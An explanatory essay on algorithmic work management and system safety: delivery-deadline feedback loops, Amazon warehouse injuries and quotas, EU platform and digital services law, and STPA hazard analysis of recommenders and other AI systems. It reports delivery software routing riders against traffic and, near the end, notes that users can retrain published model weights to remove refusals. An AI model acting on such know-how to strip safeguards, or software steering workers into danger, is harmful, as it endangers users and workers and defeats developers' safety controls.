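Large companies have automated many of the calculations in this chain, but people still carry out or supervise a large share of the decisions. Alibaba's packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, while merchants at the spare-parts chain changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products. These figures come from individual companies and different years, so they can't be combined into a percentage for all logistics.

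Pricing at the European online retailer Zalando is closer to full automation. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms set the price of the vast majority of its products, while managers monitor the algorithms and can override their prices. The researchers expect traditional industries to move towards similar arrangements.

A low override rate could mean that the software is good, that the company has made changes difficult, or that automation bias leads staff to accept bad recommendations. To tell these apart, a company could follow the software in a random share of the cases where staff want to override it, and compare the results with those of the overrides it allows. It would also need to check some recommendations that staff accepted, since any mistakes staff overlooked would be among them.

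## What happens to workers when software sets the pace?

The packing experiment at Alibaba measured packing time and how often workers changed boxes, but not whether they got sore backs. Many logistics companies judge their systems by speed, cost and punctuality, so a system can meet all its targets while its workers get hurt. The best-documented examples are food delivery in China and Amazon's warehouses in the United States.

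### The deadline loop

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of research. Chuang (2020), which translated the article into English, reports that the original link on the social network Weibo alone drew 3.16 million views.

The article was about riders for Meituan and Ele.me, the two largest food delivery platforms. In 2015 Meituan began using software to replace the people who assigned orders at its delivery stations. According to Caixin Global (2020), the software plans deliveries using restaurants' locations, their food preparation times and riders' speed. It also keeps adapting to new data, so when riders hurry to meet a deadline, it uses their faster times to set shorter deadlines.

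Suppose a typical order takes 30 minutes if the rider obeys the traffic rules, and the deadline is 34 minutes. Riders aim to finish four minutes early because a slow lift could make them late and get them fined. The software records 30-minute trips, adds a two-minute margin and sets the next deadline at 32 minutes. To finish four minutes early again, riders now have to take 28 minutes, so they run a red light. After five rounds, the deadline is 24 minutes and riders take 20, a third less than the safe time. Every order has arrived on time, and the delivery records don't show that riders ran red lights.

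Delivery software, like a social media feed, learns from behaviour it has encouraged, and a rider who refuses to hurry can't easily break this loop. Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) describes penalties for arriving even one second late, and a punctuality ranking that affects how much work a rider gets. Careful riders therefore get fewer orders and contribute less of the data the software learns from. According to the same article, the software regularly sent riders against traffic or down footpaths, so they sometimes broke the rules by following its instructions.

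The companies keep their formulas secret, so the loop is hard for outsiders to verify. *China's food delivery drivers ride the gig economy wave*, an article in the Hong Kong student publication Lion Rock Tales, reports that the average time limit fell by ten minutes in three years. The loop could explain that drop, but so could better route planning.

The accident figures are also hard to interpret. Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* cites Shanghai police figures of one death or injury every 2.5 days in the first half of 2017, or about 72 in six months. In the first half of 2019, accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324. Deliveries may also have increased, so the rise doesn't show that each trip became more dangerous. Some articles misquote the 2017 figure as one rider's death every 2.5 days.

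### What the platforms changed

Both companies responded within about a day of the *Renwu* article. According to Sixth Tone, Ele.me said it would stop punishing riders with good records for late deliveries, and Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer so that riders could slow down in traffic. Meituan also planned helmets for hands-free calls. It later told The Nation, for *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, that it gave riders regular safety training and required them to have insurance.

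Whether a buffer helps depends on how the software uses it. In the example above, adding eight minutes to the deadline once would delay the problem by only four rounds, since the loop removes two minutes each round. Adding eight minutes to the margin in the formula would reverse the loop. The margin would then be ten minutes, more than the four that riders keep in reserve, so deadlines would lengthen until riders no longer had to rush.

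In July 2021, Chinese regulators issued guidance telling food platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that assign work by software to protect workers' rights when they design pay, hours and penalties.

Riders could still lose money through errors in the data. In November 2021, The Jakarta Post (2021) described a Meituan rider who delivered a meal exactly on time, but a glitch recorded him as late and the app automatically took half his earnings for the job. We can't tell from the promises or the rules whether riding became safer. A regulator would need to compare accidents per million deliveries before and after each change, including accidents among riders whom the platforms don't count as employees.

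### How dangerous are Amazon's warehouses?

American warehouses keep better records of injuries. Employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) any injury that needs more than first aid or leads to missed work, restricted duties or a transfer. The recordable injury rate is the number of such injuries per 100 full-time workers.

In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation of Amazon. The report calculates Amazon's injury rate from OSHA data and compares it with official averages.

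| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's rate in 2023 was 21% above the average for large warehouses and 36% above the average for warehouses of every size, which was 4.8. The committee prefers the second comparison because only 168 of the 419 Amazon warehouses in the data had more than 1,000 workers. Amazon replied that its buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees, so it should be compared with large warehouses. Both claims about size can be true, since a few very large buildings can raise the average well above the size of a typical one.

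The committee's better objection to the large-warehouse average is that it mostly reflects Amazon, which employs nearly 80% of workers in American warehouses of that size. Suppose Amazon's large warehouses had 6 injuries per 100 workers and everyone else's had 3. The average would be 5.4, so Amazon would appear only 11% worse than average despite having twice the injury rate of the others. When the committee removed Amazon from the industry figures, it found Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. This comparison doesn't adjust for size, and large warehouses tend to have higher rates. The most useful figure would be the rate for large warehouses outside Amazon, but there were only 87 of them in 2023.

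Amazon also points to its courier and delivery sites, where its 2023 rate was 6.3, well below the industry average of 9.7. But we can infer little from that about people who pick and pack.

Amazon's progress on injuries is disputed, and its size depends on the starting year. Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. But its 2019 rate was 24% higher than in 2017, so the fall since 2017 is about 10%. Amazon also reports a 75% fall in injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least one day. Severe injuries may well have become rarer, but a company can also reduce this figure by moving injured workers to light duties instead of sending them home.

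### Do people get hurt because they work faster?

A high injury rate doesn't show what caused the injuries. Amazon's strongest reply to the committee is that its deliveries became faster while its injury rate fell. It attributes this to keeping products closer to customers. This is good evidence that faster delivery doesn't have to mean more injuries. But delivery speed is different from a worker's pace, since a worker may pick just as many items an hour however far away the customer lives.

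Workers told the committee that they had to pick up to 450 items an hour, or seal up to 600 small packages, one every six seconds. Software tracked their speed and idle time. The committee heard from nearly 500 workers and interviewed 135. Amazon answers that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its workforce. The interviews can show how the targets affect some workers, but not how many workers are affected.

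Amazon's own research covers far more people. Early in the pandemic in 2020, the company's injury rate fell to about 40% below the 2019 level, and a team called Project Soteria analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find out why. Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being slow and had given them unlimited unpaid time off, and the team concluded that both changes reduced injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed.

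According to the committee, the team asked to extend both policies, but Amazon's leaders refused and requested proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Amazon later reduced the share of workers it flagged for slowness from the bottom 5% to the bottom 3%, but then went back to 5%.

Amazon now calls Soteria's analysis flawed and says the company never used it. The doubts are reasonable, because much else changed in March 2020 and some workers may have avoided clinics. Injuries could also lead to warnings rather than the reverse, since a worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury only afterwards.

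In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the work. The team found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty" (a higher underlying chance of injury). But the team could not follow individual workers over time, so it acknowledged that the same sore shoulder could explain this result too. It also had no data on workers' targets.

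The two teams were partly answering different questions. Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, but a manager setting a target needs to know what happens when the same person speeds up. Experienced runners may get injured less often than beginners even when they run faster, but that doesn't mean a beginner would be safer running faster.

Washington State cited Amazon for unsafe work, including a charge of wilfully exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the state had not established that the pace was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling seriously weakens the claim that Amazon's pace causes injuries, but it doesn't prove that the pace is safe.

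### The limit Amazon didn't adopt

Around 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, studied back injuries among pickers in warehouses with robots. It recommended a limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker handled 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The team proposed enforcing the limit through the software on workers' screens, which would stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break.

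The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and nerves) by 19.1%. The average picker's workload would fall by exactly the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to the number of items. But the team also estimated that each additional 100 items per shift raises injury risk by only 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, cutting 458 items would reduce the risk by about 3% to 4%. The second estimate still links pace to injury, but it implies a much smaller benefit from slowing down.

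Amazon tested the limit in a small preliminary trial and did not adopt it. The company says the trial showed that the limit was ineffective. One of its witnesses in the Washington case said, more narrowly, that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. If the software couldn't enforce the limit, the trial can't show whether the limit would prevent injuries. Amazon could also have lowered its targets without new software.

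### What difference do the robots make?

In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers who stand in one place. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries in such warehouses, separating severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, from less severe ones (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that robots were associated with a 40% fall in severe injuries and a sharp rise in less severe ones, based on data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries* puts the rise at 77%, but this is a website about legal claims and not a strong source for the figure. A likely explanation is that workers walk and carry less, so they have fewer falls, but repeat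 the same reach all day with fewer natural pauses.

A single injury rate would hide this trade-off. In a warehouse with 2 severe and 4 minor injuries per 100 workers each year, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones would leave 1.2 severe and about 7.1 minor injuries. The total would rise from 6 to about 8.3, even though fewer workers were severely hurt. Whether this is an improvement depends on how disabling the "minor" injuries are, since the effects of a strained back can last for years.

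Other comparisons differ on whether injuries are more common at robotic warehouses. Engadget reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. A report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, put the difference at 54% in 2019, according to OnLabor. Amazon says that, in its own data for 2022, robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to time off.

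The analyses cover different years and may also use different definitions of "serious", which could change whether a strain that puts someone on light duties is counted. Simple comparisons between sites also don't separate the effect of the robots from that of other differences between the warehouses, including their targets. If managers raise the target when the robots arrive, either change could cause a rise in strain injuries.

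Keeping the robots and changing only their timing would separate the effect of pace from the effect of the robots. Project Soteria proposed a pilot of this in 2022, with a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf reached a worker. A worker who picks three items from each shelf at 12 seconds an item picks 300 an hour. A 12-second pause before each shelf would reduce that to 225 an hour, close to Elderwand's limit. If Amazon had randomly chosen which stations got the pause, it could have measured the effect of pace directly. Core AI recommended against the pilot, and Amazon cancelled it.

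The software could also protect workers without slowing them down. Amazon's algorithms direct people to store and pick products between mid-thigh and shoulder height. The company reports that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The evidence against software as such is therefore weak. The stronger concern is the targets managers set through it and the penalties for missing them.

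### Laws on warehouse quotas

Several American states now regulate those targets. By December 2024, the Senate committee counted four states that required warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over warehouse quotas in June 2024. Amazon said it had no "fixed quotas".

That defence shows how hard it is to define a quota. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves each week, adjusted for factors such as the season. It argues that this keeps the expectations reasonable because most workers already meet them. But if everyone speeds up to avoid a warning, the expectations can rise too, much as the delivery deadlines got shorter. Ranking workers has a similar problem. If software flags the slowest 5% of 1,000 packers, it flags 50 people however fast the group works. In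 2020 Amazon limited this by sending warnings only to people who worked at less than half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

Telling workers about a quota doesn't make it safe. A proposed federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would also prohibit quotas that prevent workers from following safety rules or using the bathroom, and would require OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. Senator Edward J. Markey introduced the bill in May 2024 and a bipartisan version that September (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2024), but it had not become law when the committee published its report. Without such a law, federal inspectors had little financial leverage over a large company, since the maximum OSHA penalty was just over $16,000 for each serious violation.

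### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that delivery riders and other people who find work through apps are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. As The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains, automated monitoring and decision-making can be part of the evidence of that control. Once the presumption applies, the platform has to prove that the person isn't an employee.

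Employment status affects safety as well as pay. Article 12 of the directive requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to employees' health, including accidents, and prohibits using those systems in ways that put undue pressure on employees. Riders whom the law treats as self-employed don't get this protection. The directive also gives workers a right to human review of significant decisions, and Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) notes that it bans dismissal by algorithm.

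The directive doesn't set a minimum delivery time, so inspectors and courts will have to decide when a deadline creates undue pressure. They will need accident data that platforms may not collect. A 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that the average delivery rider in Germany has almost one traffic accident a year, while new riders have about five in their first year. Warehouse pickers with ordinary employment contracts generally fall outside the directive, even if software sets their pace in much the same way.

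Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by EUobserver, adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only three countries that had put the directive into law, not including Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft, including Germany.

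The European Commission can now take late countries to court, where they can be fined. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the delays were not especially dramatic where elections had interrupted the work, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the new law to weaken protections for workers in other industries.

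## How is a whole system examined for hazards?

The Platform Work Directive requires companies to assess the risks their software poses to workers, but it doesn't give a procedure. They could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which applies Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. Google calls it a "paper and pencil method", since it needs no special equipment, but it does need people who know how the system works.

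### The four steps

STPA starts with losses, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) define in their handbook for the method as anything unacceptable to those with a stake in the system, such as a death, a leak of private data or a failed mission. The analyst then identifies hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard because the plant's designers have some control over it, whereas the wind that carries the material to a city is part of the environment. A component failure, such as "brake failure", is only one possible cause of a hazard, so an analyst who starts there may overlook other causes.

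The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends commands, called control actions, to whatever is below it in the diagram and receives feedback. It also has a *process model*, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong. An arrow between two boxes means that one can instruct the other, but the other may not obey.

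In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- the controller doesn't give the command when it should;
- it gives the command when it shouldn't;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

The same command can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes should engage after landing but not during takeoff.

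The last step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen, or how a correct command could fail to take effect. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft lands but its brake computer doesn't brake, because it has registered the aircraft as stationary. This can happen when the anti-skid system briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero while the aircraft is still moving.

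### Losses and hazards in a teenager's feed

A hypothetical video app with many teenage users shows how the steps fit together. Its analysts might begin with three losses: injury to a teenager's physical or mental health, loss of sleep, and loss of access to useful information. They could then name three hazards:

1. The app repeatedly shows a teenager videos that promote extreme dieting.
2. The app keeps a teenager watching late into the night.
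3. The app withholds videos that could help a teenager recover from an eating disorder.

Listing the third hazard keeps the analysts from solving the first by blocking every video about food. "A teenager watches videos" would not belong on the list, because the app is meant for watching videos. "The software fails to recognise a dieting video" is a possible cause of the first hazard, so it belongs in a later step.

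Such hazards are harder to define than those of a car or an aircraft. Liu and Dean compare a car's autopilot with a program that recommends what to read next. Engineers can observe whether the car hits something, but a recommender's designers can't directly observe whether it is making someone more depressed. The first hazard avoids part of this problem by referring to the videos, which the company can count, though doctors, teenagers and the company would still have to agree on how many are too many.

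### Who controls whom

The control structure for the app might look like this, with the most authority at the top:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Rules, orders, fines | Risk reports, audits, complaints |
| Company | Ranking software | Weights, limits, updates | Viewing time, surveys, test results |
| Company | Moderators | Policies, staffing, targets | Decisions, appeals, backlogs |
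| Company | Creators | Terms, payments, suspensions | Uploads, audience figures |
| Moderators | Videos on the app | Remove, restrict or label a video | Reports from users, automatic flags |
| Ranking software | The teenager's feed | Recommend videos or hold them back | Viewing time, likes, skips |
| Teenager | Their own feed | Skip, hide, report, close the app | What appears on the screen |

Creators have no authority over the ranking software, but they influence it through the videos they upload and the labels they choose. If a teenager lingers on a dieting video, the software recommends more like it. Creators see the extra views and make similar videos, while the company sees viewing time rise. The regulator may learn of the problem months later.

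The teenager appears both as a controller and as someone the software influences. Liu and Dean treat the user as the process that the recommender controls, but they admit that this language poorly fits people with free will. They also note that an analyst can reverse the roles and treat the user as the controller, which would draw attention to other problems, such as a "not interested" button that has no effect.

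The table shows two gaps even before the third step. Moderators judge one video at a time, but the first hazard comes from a series of videos, each of which may be acceptable by itself. And the ranking software records how long a teenager watches, but not whether they wanted to stop.

### One control action, four ways to go wrong

One of the software's control actions is to hold back extreme-dieting videos, which means to stop recommending them to a particular teenager for a while. It could be unsafe in each of the four ways:

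| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't hold back dieting videos when a teenager has already seen many that day | 1 |
| Wrongly given | The software holds back recovery videos along with dieting videos when a teenager is looking for help | 3 |
| Wrongly timed | The software starts holding back dieting videos hours after the teenager has passed the limit | 1 |
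| Wrong duration | The software stops holding back dieting videos after a day, while the teenager's viewing record still favours them | 1 |

Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The analysts would include the first entry even if the app already had parental controls, because in STPA they assume the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work. They would then do the same for every other action in the diagram, including the company's. For example, it would be unsafe for managers to approve a ranking update that makes more teenagers pass the limit.

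Next, they would look for reasons the software might not hold back the videos. The teenager may have given a false date of birth, so the software treats them as an adult. Creators may have learned to misspell the labels the software looks for. The software may count long viewing times as a sign of enjoyment, or managers may have removed the limit because it reduced those times. The ranking software may also work correctly while a separate program promotes the same videos through notifications.

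From these scenarios, the analysts can write a requirement for the ranking software:

*Once a teenager has seen five extreme-dieting videos within 24 hours, the software must stop recommending more within one minute, in every part of the app including notifications, for at least 14 days. It must continue to recommend videos about recovery.*

The numbers are placeholders for the company to settle with doctors and teenagers. Engineers could test the requirement with accounts that imitate a teenager's viewing.

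A requirement for the organisation might be:

*The company must give its child-safety team a weekly count of teenagers who pass the limit. Managers may not release a ranking update that raises this count without the team's approval.*

An auditor could check this against the company's release records. But the count would miss every teenager the software treats as an adult, so the team would need another source, such as a survey in schools.

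### Published analyses of recommenders

Liu and Dean analyze real recommenders more briefly, without following the four steps. They ask whether the recommender meets four conditions for controlling any process: a goal that includes safety limits, actions that can affect the process, an adequate model of it, and enough feedback. They trace Facebook's trouble with "meaningful social interactions" to a poor model of how people would respond, and the disturbing videos on YouTube Kids to poor feedback.

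Their third case concerns the goal. Researchers found that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by race and gender, partly because its software predicted who would find each advertisement relevant. American law prohibits such discrimination in housing and employment. But finding the people most likely to click does not require reaching different groups equally, so better predictions could have made the problem worse.

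These were all known failures, so the paper can't show that the method would have found them in advance. Liu and Dean also consider only the loop between software and user. A full STPA of a recommender would have to cover more, including the company's part of the diagram, which is where the requirement about ranking updates came from in the teenage example.

*Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram* (Zanon Brenck, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combined STPA with interviews of young adults in Brazil. The interviewees rarely mentioned moderation, although companies and governments often treat misinformation as a moderation problem. Some health professionals said that the platform's incentives pushed them to oversimplify their posts. The thesis proposes warnings on distressing content, verified accounts for trusted institutions, a filter that lets users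 choose validated information, and ways to break up echo chambers. It leaves the question of whether these would work in practice to later research.

### Trials on other AI systems

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) tried STPA on two systems that affect millions of Americans. One gives doctors and pharmacists a score for how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs. The other is face recognition for police investigations. The researchers had no inside access to either, so they worked from manuals, patents, testimony and earlier studies.

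The first steps of the drug score analysis revealed a mismatch between the system's purpose and what the score measures. States adopted such scores to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the model is designed to detect drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescribed drugs. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the monitoring programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. This doesn't prove that the scores caused any deaths, since illegal fentanyl was spreading in the same period, but the control structure suggests how they could have. Doctors receive ratings based on their patients as a group, so a doctor might refuse to treat someone in pain to protect that rating, and the patient might then buy drugs elsewhere.

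Jatho and colleagues also cite research on models built from similar data. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were correctly flagged, and they made up 37% of all the patients the model was meant to find. At those rates, a model screening a million patients would flag 10,000, including 8,900 who don't need the intervention, and miss about 1,900 who do. STPA gave the researchers a way to trace what such errors might lead doctors and patients to do.

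The analysis of face recognition lists 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the software picks out someone who resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and police arrest the wrong person. Much of the analysis treats developers' decisions as control actions. For example, it is unsafe for developers to build the model before defining what social and ethical success would mean.

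The researchers acknowledge that most of these dangers were already known. Identifying the mismatch in the drug scores had taken substantial research, so finding it with STPA is some evidence that the method saves work. But the problem is easier to find for a team that has read the earlier research.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, worked more closely with developers. They examined a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give each patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin program, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. From this work they developed PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA to AI.

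They found that the four steps still worked but needed some changes. The list of losses had to go beyond injury and damage to include privacy, patients' comfort and artists' creativity. The diagram also had to allow roles to change. A sepsis warning is feedback if the doctor is free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctor. Some scenarios arose because retraining or new uses had outpaced the safeguards, a possibility that analysts don't usually consider for a machine with fixed abilities.

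In the sepsis case, an audit might find the model accurate enough, but a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misunderstood a correct one. An analyst can use the control structure to trace such a death to missing training data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the model, or a combination of these.

We can't tell from either study how much harm STPA prevents. The researchers judged the results of their own analyses, and nobody compared similar systems developed with and without the method.

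### Examining a system part by part

A more traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s. The analyst lists the functions of each part, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effects are, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying them gives a priority number:

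priority = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Suppose a filter fails to remove private data from a training set, and this failure scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority of 120. A less serious failure that happens more often, with scores of 4, 6 and 5, also gets 120. The numbers help a team decide what to fix first, but they can make very different problems look equal.

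In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to an image generator for artists. In the stage that prepares the training data, they found 22 possible failures with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The model would then be less useful to artists from those groups.

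STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal standards might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The FMEA didn't include this because it listed only the filtering steps. An analyst could have added "hand over the requirements" as a step and asked how it might fail. But STPA's diagram includes both teams from the start, so the analyst is less likely to forget the handover.

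Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach STPA, so they have an interest in that result. *Beyond the ML Model* offers weaker support because one researcher led both analyses, and what she learned from one could have influenced the other.

### Google's experience

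Google's site reliability engineers now use Leveson's STPA on the company's own services, according to a Google article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Google says in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that its engineers are also adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), the slides for a workshop by MIT and Google, works through one control action in detail. When a new version of a service causes errors, an engineer can roll it back to the previous version. Not rolling back while customers are affected is unsafe, but rolling back is also unsafe if the old version has a security flaw or no longer works with the database. Stopping the rollback halfway is unsafe too, because some customers will still get the faulty version.

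In several scenarios, the engineer correctly decides to roll back, but the rollback doesn't go through. A freeze on changes may block it, or it may need a colleague's approval. In another scenario, someone has already made an emergency repair by hand. The system detects that the service no longer matches its records and blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the repair. That check is a sensible safeguard, but here it prolongs the outage.

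Thomas and colleagues report that Google found seven critical flaws, in 26 hours of engineers' work, in a design that managers had already approved for release. According to the slides, the analysis prevented a major outage that would have affected every user in one region. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who promote the method, and nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen. Google could test the method by giving the same designs to two groups of engineers, one using STPA and one using its usual reviews, and comparing the flaws they find.

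### What STPA can't settle

Two competent teams can analyze the same system differently. One might include only the video app's software and staff, while another also includes parents, schools and advertisers. Only the second is likely to ask whether advertisers' demands affect what teenagers see. *Beyond the ML Model* warns that the scope chosen can change the results drastically. *From Silos to Systems* suggests giving the task to several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

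Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, meaning that any unsafe action will fit one of them. The analysts still have to think of each action, however. If nobody on the team knows that teenagers use second accounts to hide their viewing from their parents, the analysis may miss that scenario.

STPA also produces no probabilities. Its developers think that estimates of how often software or people will fail are unreliable, and that designers should try to prevent an unsafe action however unlikely it seems. This is reasonable early in a project, when designs are easy to change. But a company with 200 unsafe control actions on its list and time to address 20 has to choose among them. It can rank them by the losses they could cause, but it needs another method to measure how often they occur, such as the experiments and holdout groups that platforms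 already use.

Inside access also makes a large difference. Jatho and colleagues could infer the purpose of the drug scores from public manuals, but an outsider couldn't learn that a safety team received a requirement too late, or that managers removed a limit to protect viewing time. The diagram also simplifies relationships between people. It shows one person controlling and the other responding, which doesn't easily describe two colleagues who decide together.

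### The Digital Services Act

European law requires the largest platforms to examine their recommenders. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental well-being.

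The assessment must consider how the recommender system, moderation, advertising, terms of service and use of data contribute to the risks. Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, such as changing the recommender or the design of the app. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

These provisions cover many of the boxes in the diagram of the video app, but they don't require a company to show how the boxes are connected. A company could discuss recommendations in one chapter of its report and moderation in another without noticing that nobody monitors the series of videos a teenager sees. The Act also requires companies to consider how probable each risk is, so STPA wouldn't be enough by itself. A company could use STPA to find out how harm might arise, then use its own data to estimate how often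 it does.

An independent auditor paid by the platform checks its compliance every year. The platform must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, but it can remove confidential information. The first large group of platforms assessed their risks in 2023, but the public couldn't read the assessments until late November 2024, when the ranking software might already have changed many times.

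In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of organisations that monitor the law, criticised these first reports for concentrating on harmful content posted by users and paying too little attention to risks from the design of the platforms, including their recommenders. It also wanted more data on whether the companies' safeguards worked. Outsiders need such data because a list of safeguards shows only that a company has control actions available, not what happens when it uses them.

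The European Commission enforces these duties. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission said TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards and promised not to bring them back to the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024.

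The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, not for the risks of X's recommender. In January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation of the recommender to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok, the company's language model.

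In February 2026, in a case closer to the teenage example, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. In STPA's terms, the Commission was saying that TikTok had feedback about a hazard and didn't use it.

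The Commission also doubted TikTok's safeguards. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders, and its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested changes to the basic design, including real breaks at night and a different recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. They were preliminary, so it had the right to respond before any final decision.

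## When is it enough to test the model alone?

Testing a model takes only the model and a set of tasks, whereas examining a whole system takes inside access, people who know how the system works, and often real users. Testing the model alone is enough for some questions, and for a few it is the only test anyone can run in time.

### What model tests do well

A developer can easily repeat a model test, running the same thousand tasks on every new version to see which scores have changed. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, needed 1,298 people to test three chatbots, and newer models had taken the lead before they published.

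Repetition also helps with rare behaviour. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 runs, that limit is about 1 in 1,000. Testers could not ask 3,000 patients to risk the same mistake. But the limit holds only for the conditions of the test.

Some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, a developer has reason to restrict it before knowing who the customers will be. A low score is also useful, because if skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time can't get a model to do something, an ordinary user probably can't either.

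Model tests matter most when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and use it without the developer seeing what they ask. The developer can't take the weights back, so testing has to happen before release. Testers should retrain the model for harmful tasks and measure what it can do, because users may remove its refusals within a week of release.

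### "AI safety is not a model property"

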